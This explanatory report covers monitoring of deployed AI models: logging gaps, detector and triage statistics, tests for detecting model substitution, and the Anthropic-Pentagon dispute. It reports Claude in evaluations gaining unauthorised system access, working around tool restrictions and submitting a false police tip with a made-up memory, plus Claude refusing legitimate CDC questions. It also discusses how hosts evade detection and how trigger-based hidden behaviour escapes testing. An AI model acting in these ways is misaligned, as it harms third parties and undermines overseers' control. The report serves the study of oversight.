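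Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most institutions would never have encountered it, but an AI research group might have encountered it often. Anthropic's current documentation lists developing competing models among the reasons for an open refusal, which suggests that it has since made at least part of the safeguard visible. Customers have to either trust Anthropic about this or test the answers themselves.

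These gaps all concern requests that reach the gateway, but many requests never do. When an employee uses a vendor's own chat product through a company seat, the vendor holds the records, and the employer sees only what the product and the contract allow. When an employee pastes a memo into a personal account on a phone, the employer has no record. Contractors' software may also call a model through the contractor's account. The owner can close some of these routes by blocking chat sites on the office network and pointing coding tools at the gateway, but it can't stop employees from using personal accounts on their phones.

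The requests missing from the log are probably not a random sample. Someone planning to misuse a model has good reason to avoid a system that records names, and so does an employee whose requests the gateway keeps refusing. A log without signs of misuse is therefore weak evidence that an institution has no problem, and stricter rules at the gateway can reduce those signs by driving people to use models outside it.

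### Ten harmful requests in a million

Suppose now that the log is complete. An institution handles a million requests a day and ten of them are harmful. It runs a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds like a good detector. If N is the number of requests, h the number of harmful ones, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the number of alerts is

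sh + f(N − h)

The first part is 0.9 × 10 = 9 real alerts. The second is 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000 false alerts. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If a reviewer can check 200 alerts a day, the institution needs 50 reviewers, each with less than two and a half minutes per alert. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every five or six working days. Reviewers who dismiss all the alerts in between will presumably dismiss some of the real cases too.

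Because harmful requests are so rare, nearly all of the cost of monitoring comes from reviewing harmless ones. A detector that caught all ten harmful requests would add one real alert a day and barely change the workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 alerts a day and eliminate the need for 45 reviewers.

An owner can reduce that cost in several ways, each with its own price. The figures below are illustrative daily averages:

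| Approach | Harmful requests found | False alarms | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on all requests | 9 | 10,000 | 50 |
| The same detector at a stricter setting, catching 60% with 0.05% false alarms | 6 | 500 | 3 |
| A second model checks each alert, passing on 90% of real ones and 2% of false ones | 8.1 | 200 | 1 |
| The first detector on only 20,000 requests, containing 6 of the 10 harmful ones | 5.4 | 200 | 1 |

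Adding a second check, or triage, looks best here. If the second model costs three cents per alert, the institution pays about $300 a day and avoids hiring 49 people. But the assumed 2% is optimistic, because the only harmless requests that reach the second model are those the first detector wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be confusing. The owner should measure the second model's false-alarm rate on real alerts, since a rate measured on ordinary traffic will be too low.

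Narrower rules cover only the requests where harm is most likely. The 20,000 requests might be those in which an agent submits a form or sends a message outside the institution. A reviewer can understand such a rule and act on an alert quickly. But nobody checks for the other four harmful requests, and the owner may not know they exist.

Grouping alerts by person can help even more if the harm comes from a few people. If the million requests come from 50,000 staff who make 20 each in a day, an innocent person has about a 0.1% chance of triggering three or more false alarms. Reviewers who look only at people with at least three alerts that day would therefore see around 50 innocent people instead of 10,000 false alarms. Someone who made all ten harmful requests would almost certainly be on the list, but the rule would miss almost everyone if ten different people made one each. False alarms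 tend to fall on the same people, such as a security team that writes about malware all day, so the real list would include more than 50 innocent people.

Anthropic did triage of this kind when it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic reported the three incidents on July 30, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

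Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging evidence for triage, because the method recovered every case Anthropic already knew about. But the results also depend heavily on which transcripts are searched. The January transcript had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, and the first search missed it because it covered a different set of transcripts.

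All of this finds problems only after they have happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check for the company's own tests, a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A check that stops work automatically must raise very few false alarms, which is easier to achieve for one specific behaviour than for "harm" in general.

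### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes a case in which the company had all the records but still took weeks to notice the problem. It covers four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

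Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). One of the pages concerned an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

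Claude sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, about ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported, and they then found the tip in their own records. Their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By these dates the delay was closer to twelve weeks, including the nine days after Anthropic found the tip.

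Few institutions will have as much control over a model as Anthropic had here. It trained Claude, wrote the instructions, ran the test and kept the transcripts. It can also read the reasoning that Claude's customers cannot. The gaps in a customer's log therefore don't explain the delay, so Anthropic must have had trouble searching the records or knowing what to search for.

A general detector would have had trouble spotting the tip, because the model's job was to complete tasks on web pages and a polite message in a contact form looks like a completed task. The message was harmful because the site belonged to the police and the model had made up a memory. By September 9, when Anthropic published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts, the tip was more than seven weeks old. The scan covered break-ins, which don't include false statements on public forms.

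A much simpler rule would have worked, such as flagging every form that a model submitted to a government website or stopping the test browser from submitting forms at all. Such rules are obvious now, but someone had to think of them before July. Anthropic is relying on prevention for now, and has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this sort of behaviour.

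In Anthropic's defence, it found the tip itself and disclosed it, and it may watch its internal tests less closely than its customers' traffic. An ordinary agency would have far fewer records to search and a better idea of what its staff normally do, but it would also have fewer engineers and an incomplete log. The police had a copy of the tip for the same twelve weeks and didn't notice it either.

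### The case against keeping everything

Staff have good reasons to object to the simple response to all these gaps, which is to record every prompt in full and keep it forever. People type things into a chat page that they would never put in an official file, including a colleague's medical condition or a half-formed complaint about a manager. An early version of the logging conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that could capture prompts to let its user turn capture off, and listed privacy among the reasons. A full log is also more valuable to a thief, and the attacks on LiteLLM showed how data can be stolen from a gateway.

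An institution that logs everything may be legally required to delete some of the text, preserve some of it and disclose some of it. European data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. In the United States, an agency's prompts may count as federal records, which the agency may destroy only on an approved schedule and which the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts can also order a private company to hand over its logs to an opponent in a lawsuit.

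The usual reply is to limit how long the text is kept. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and the January break-in after about seven months, so GSA's 30-day limit for raw prompts and answers would have erased the full text of both before they were found. A better arrangement is to keep the numbers and names in the log for a year or more, delete most of the text after a month, and preserve the text of anything that triggers an alert. This wouldn't have saved the transcript of the tip, which apparently triggered no alert. But if the log also kept the addresses of websites that agents visited, an investigator could still have found the visit to the police site and asked the police for their copy of the tip.

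Access rules address a separate concern, which is who reads the text. Software can scan every prompt while people see only the alerts, and the institution can record each time someone opens one. False alarms also reduce privacy, because each one puts an innocent person's words in front of a reviewer. The single detector in the example would do that 10,000 times a day, and the version with triage about 200 times, so triage improves both monitoring and privacy.

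Redacting the stored copy also helps. Changing the live conversation is riskier. On its newest models, Anthropic checks that earlier messages still match the encrypted reasoning that follows them, and it may reject the request if a gateway has removed a name from those messages.

Sampling is the most private option, since reviewers read a small random share of requests and the institution need not keep the text of the rest. It works well for common faults. If 5% of a model's summaries contain an error, a random sample of 500 will contain about 25 bad ones, enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. But sampling is close to useless for rare harm. If ten of the million daily requests are harmful, reviewers who read a 1% sample, or 10,000 requests a day, would find about one harmful request every ten days and miss the other 99. An owner who mainly wants to know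 whether the model does good work can sample requests and delete the rest. An owner who wants to catch all ten harmful requests has to scan everything, at least by machine, and staff should know that before they use the system.

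## Detecting a change in the model behind the interface

An institution usually tests a model before giving it to staff, and the results stay useful only while the same model keeps answering. The gateway's log is a weak check on whether the model has changed, because the vendor or host supplies the model name it records and can change what runs under that name.

### How a model changes under the same name

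A model's name covers more than its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count the vendor's own system prompts, misuse classifiers, serving software and hardware among the parts that can affect an answer. Vendors update these on their own schedules. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the change within four days, but the model kept its name throughout, so users could not tell which version they had.

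Some changes are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. xAI's Grok chatbot also ran with altered system prompts three times that year, because of rogue employees or bad updates.

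Other changes save the host money. A host can quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. The compressed model's answers are usually similar to the original's, but not identical. A host can also stop serving an old model and send its traffic to a different one. In January 2026 the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct. It announced this in a public changelog, but an application that still requested the old model would have kept working.

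The same model name can select different models depending on how the customer connects. In Anthropic's coding tool, the short name "fable" normally selects Claude Fable 5.1, but it selects Fable 5 for people who connect through Anthropic's gateway for its apps.

### Pinning and retirement

The standard protection is version pinning, which fixes a deployment to one named release. OpenAI explained in 2023 that it let API customers keep an older version because a new release can do worse on some tasks even if it improves on most measures. The explanation is quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

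Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. From the 4.6 generation onwards, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to one fixed release. For earlier models, the undated name pointed to the most recent dated release, so only the dated name was fixed. The promise may not cover safeguards, since Anthropic appears to have changed Fable 5's hidden safeguard without renaming the model.

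Customers have no direct way to check such promises. Ristea and Mavroudis tried to use OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code that came with each answer and was meant to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months in 2026, they repeatedly sent one prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Even the dated, pinned names returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's answers. New hardware or serving software could also produce a new code, so these results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights. But an owner who treated every new code as a warning would get constant warnings. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

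Pinning also lasts only until the vendor retires the release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's retirement list shows only three months' notice for pinned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, with no reason given. In some cases, a customer may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

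In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60. Anthropic also tentatively says it will not retire new models for at least a year after release. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate, and Anthropic warns cloud customers not to rely on an email from it. Requests to a model fail once Anthropic retires it, which is easier to notice than a redirect to another model.

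### Rerunning a fixed test set

The simplest way to detect a change is to keep a set of questions with known answers, ideally taken from the institution's own work, and to run it through the gateway on a schedule. How many questions the owner needs depends on how small a fall in accuracy matters. If accuracy is p₁ before a change and p₂ after it, the number of questions per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

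The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 questions per version. A fall from 90% to 80% would need about 200, and a fall from 90% to 88% would need about 3,800.

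The formula assumes a fresh set of questions each time. An owner who reruns the same questions can compare the answers one by one and needs fewer questions. If 7% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, about 280 questions give the same power.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. At 5% significance, weekly runs would produce two or three a year on average even if the model never changed. An unusually good first run is a worse problem because every later run will look like a decline, so the owner should test the first version several times. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a statistic that accumulates evidence over successive runs, so the owner can check as often as they like and still control the rate of false alarms.

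An owner should also store the questions and all past answers outside the vendor's systems. OpenAI scheduled its testing product, Evals, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move to another tool.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known use of a fixed test set also shows how easily people can misread the results. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. On one task, judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also no longer wrote out its working when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

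The first version of the paper reported a much larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers in that version were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reran the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". On this reading, OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, and neither version could do the task. The essay distinguishes capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent adjustments can alter.

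The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites. Its results support the objection for the June model, which called 98.7% of the numbers composite and so scored about 50%. The March model's 84% is harder to dismiss as guessing. However, Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in five, while the essay's test excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March model could probably spot the easy composites but not the hard ones.

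The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less to an institution than to science. The June model also added text around the code it wrote, which stopped the code from running as it stood, and a program that relied on the old format would have failed even if the code was correct. AI as Normal Technology makes this point too. But Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate dated names, so their study shows the changes customers could avoid by pinning the March version, at least until OpenAI retired it.

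Small differences between runs mean little, because the same version doesn't always repeat its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured this variation at 2.8% and 7.0%. It also cites more recent work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, which was not pinned to a fixed version. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

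### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A fixed test set needs right answers, which many tasks don't have. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid this requirement by asking whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The owner collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the endpoint under test (an endpoint is one model as one host serves it). The comparison uses a similarity score k, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

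D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(r, a)]

Here r and r′ are two answers from the reference, a and a′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E means the average over many pairs. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 11. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

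To find out whether 4 is large, the owner shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates D, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of those shuffles give a D of 4 or more, the p-value is 0.01, which means chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text). They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one task its version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang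 co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the work before publication.

A change in a model's output distribution doesn't necessarily make the model worse. On a coding task, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied how a host could evade these tests. When the host sent only a fifth of requests to a quantized model, the distribution test did no better than chance. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantized version, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Software trained to recognise each model's writing style was right about 50% of the time on quantized models, no better than chance. Quantization also barely changed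 benchmark scores, with Llama 3 70B dropping from 78.2% to 77.8% on a general-knowledge exam.

If a quantized model does the institution's own work equally well, the owner may not care much. It is more worrying if the host recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. An owner can make this harder by keeping the questions private and mixing them with ordinary requests, which is easy for whoever runs the gateway.

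### Models resold under the wrong name

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by fingerprinting, which sends a set of carefully designed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more were unusually far from the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small model with public weights.

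Zhang and colleagues measured their methods' errors on six endpoints they built, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The distribution test had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7% of the substitutions.

The results also show why an owner needs more than one kind of test. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to run Qwen2.5 7B, a cheaper model. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen scores 42.9% and the real GPT-4o mini scores 44.6%, too close for a test of ordinary size to tell them apart. But the gap is wider on competition mathematics, where they score 3.3% and 14.4%. Checking only the model's identity would have missed the poor performance of three resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fingerprinting matched all three to the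 right model, but they averaged about 37% on a medical exam where Google's own API scored 83.8%.

A government agency is unlikely to buy from a shadow API, and the results for three such services can't be applied to Azure or Bedrock. Those results are useful mainly as a trial of the detection methods on hosts with a motive to cheat. Such hosts may also learn to pass the tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

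### Closed weights leave no trusted reference

Gao and colleagues could test Llama endpoints because anyone can download Meta's weights and generate reference answers. Only the vendor and the hosts it authorises can run Claude or GPT. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the vendor's own API, but then has to trust the vendor, and the comparison will not reveal a change the vendor makes everywhere.

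The other option is to compare an endpoint with its own past behavior. Chauvin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum and look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to start the model's reply. A tiny change to the model then makes one of the words stop appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these, the Mistral redirect. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year at the prices of these models, most of which are inexpensive.

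The method doesn't work everywhere. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from its newest API version, and its older versions reject any change to the setting on Claude 4.7 and later models. The method also failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first words the model wrote.

Comparing a model's new answers with its earlier ones can show that the model has changed since the owner started measuring, but not that it was the right model on the first day, for example the one the vendor described in its published safety tests. After the vendor retires a release, the owner can't put new questions to it and has only the answers already saved.

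Secure hardware could prove which model is running. A chip can sign a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer can check later answers against it. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way, total throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, though the first word took 16% longer to arrive. The method requires the host to offer the service and someone to publish a trustworthy record of the correct weights. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the proof fails if the provider controls the whole signing system.

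### Causes and untested inputs

When a test finds a change, the owner still has to work out why. New weights, quantization, a different system prompt or a faulty server can all lower a score by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the collapse of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they state that a mismatch doesn't prove intent. Owning the gateway lets the owner check whether its own staff changed the instructions, redaction rules or routing that week. For everything beyond the gateway, it has to ask the vendor or host.

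Passing a test also doesn't rule out misbehavior on requests that nobody tried. If a model answers 680 questions without misbehaving, the owner can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.4% of similar questions. At a million requests a day, that could still mean more than 4,000 bad answers. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, so a test of 680 ordinary questions would include an average of 0.2 affected ones.

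Even that calculation holds only if the test questions resemble real use. Someone who deliberately alters a model, as US officials have feared a vendor might, could make it behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appears. The owner could run the test set every hour for a year without detecting the change if none of the questions included that trigger.

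## Who can see and stop a model running on government networks

In early 2026, US officials said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its model. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Anthropic sued in two courts. The filings give an unusually clear view of an arrangement in which the deployer and its contractors, rather than the vendor, hold nearly all of the middleware layer.

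The dispute began in contract talks in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could pick a target and launch the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

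On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled on August 27 without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the material facts.

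### What Anthropic could see and do

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in deployment ended when it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Judge Lin found that after that, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what anyone typed into it.

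A deployed Claude model also doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches a program. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Before the new model is installed, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

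Most of this evidence came from Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in showing that the company was harmless. But the government had just as strong an interest in contradicting them and offered no evidence that they were wrong, so their account is more credible than a vendor's assurances usually are.

The commercial version of Claude has three protections against misuse. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards were much weaker. A monitoring safeguard scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not block a request or change an answer.

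Judge Lin did not say whether anyone at the Pentagon read the scores. If nobody did, the Pentagon had no more monitoring capacity than most institutions, even though it had more telemetry.

The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Suppose an analyst had asked Claude Gov to compile profiles of thousands of Americans. Claude might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see the request directly. It could have learned of the request only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper, and could then have complained, sued or declined to renew the contract. A customer could therefore break the two rules at the centre of the dispute without the vendor noticing.

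The government, by contrast, could stop Claude at any time, and civilian agencies soon did. On the day of Trump's order, GSA told agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the government, also blocked access to Claude immediately. The Pentagon allowed a longer period, 180 days, for removing Claude from the military systems that relied on it. But the quick shutdowns are good evidence that whoever controls access can stop a model without the vendor's help.

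They also complicate the idea that this power makes a model safer. Lin later ruled that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products. The agencies were following a social media post by the president and had found no fault in Claude. Their control over access let them comply within hours or days. A federal court restored the earlier position about four weeks later.

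### The refusals at the CDC

The government also relied repeatedly on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. A model that Anthropic has trained to be cautious with questions about dangerous diseases can easily refuse legitimate questions from people who study them.

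These refusals came with the commercial model. Whoever ran the CDC's interface could have logged them, reworded the standing instructions or sent the questions to another vendor, any of which might have helped. But the layer's owner could not retrain Claude or turn off Anthropic's safeguards. According to Judge Lin's order, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. She found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness or was unhappy with the solution.

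The incident supports both sides to some extent. Anthropic saw it as a case of a customer using the wrong version of a product, which the company then put right. To the government, it proved that a vendor's safety decisions can stop an agency's lawful work, and that the agency may need the vendor's cooperation to resume it. Claude Gov reduces this problem because it is tailored to government users, but Anthropic still decides how to tailor it.

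### The case for distrusting a vendor without access

The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 2 memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration on March 17, he still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. In a second declaration a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

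The government's remaining argument is better than the one it abandoned. Nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a large model's weights, and tests miss any behaviour that their questions don't trigger. The Pentagon could refuse every new version, but its enemies would soon have better models. It must therefore keep accepting products it cannot fully check, which gives it good reason to care about the intentions of the company that makes them.

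Michael gave several reasons for doubting Anthropic's intentions. He said the company had insisted on limits that went beyond the law. He said its leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call Anthropic in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

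Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the government's concern in more general terms for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He argued that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. This worry is reasonable, because no commander wants to depend on a software company's response during a battle.

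However, on the facts Lin found, a commander who didn't call would have broken a contract, but Claude would have kept working. In its memo, the Pentagon treated a contractual promise as if it were a technical means of stopping the model. The executive's question also didn't lead to any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to how the military had used Claude.

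Judge Lin had three main answers to the argument about new versions. First, the government offered no evidence that its own tests would fail to find a vulnerability, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found any wrongdoing. Second, it controlled when a new version would go into service, so it had time to hear Anthropic's side first. Third, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only "trust" to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, and the memo's case for distrust rested largely on the company's statements to the press.

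The third answer matters most in the lawsuit, since the government had singled out one company. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to own the middleware around a vendor's model, because if every model is equally opaque, every deployer has to trust whoever trained its model, and switching vendors only changes whom it has to trust. The Pentagon's side held the interface, the prompts, the risk scores and the off switch, but its lawyers still argued that these were not enough.

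Some of the Pentagon's conduct suggests that its officials were less worried about sabotage than its lawyers were. Three days before the designation was first announced, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

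### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Lin found for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also set aside the designation. The statute behind it, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as a law about covert attacks, which didn't cover a company that openly insists on contract terms.

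Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power to issue his order at all. The ruling also doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose its own vendors and end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

Hegseth had made a second designation under section 4713 of Title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Congress assigned challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on the panel upheld the designation, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas.

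| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Court set the designation aside | Designation stands |

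Katsas and fellow judge Neomi Rao relied on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. The company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution, and it has disabled some tasks altogether, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The question about an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

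Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority didn't find one, but answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority accepted that the company probably had "noble intentions", but held that motives were irrelevant under the law at issue. It also accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

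The two courts largely described different stages of the same process, and both descriptions are accurate. Lin focused on Anthropic's lack of control over a model after delivery, and Katsas on the influence Anthropic has before delivery over how the model will behave. An institution that controls everything after delivery can prevent a vendor from interfering with a running system, but it has no say in the training that determines which requests the system will carry out.

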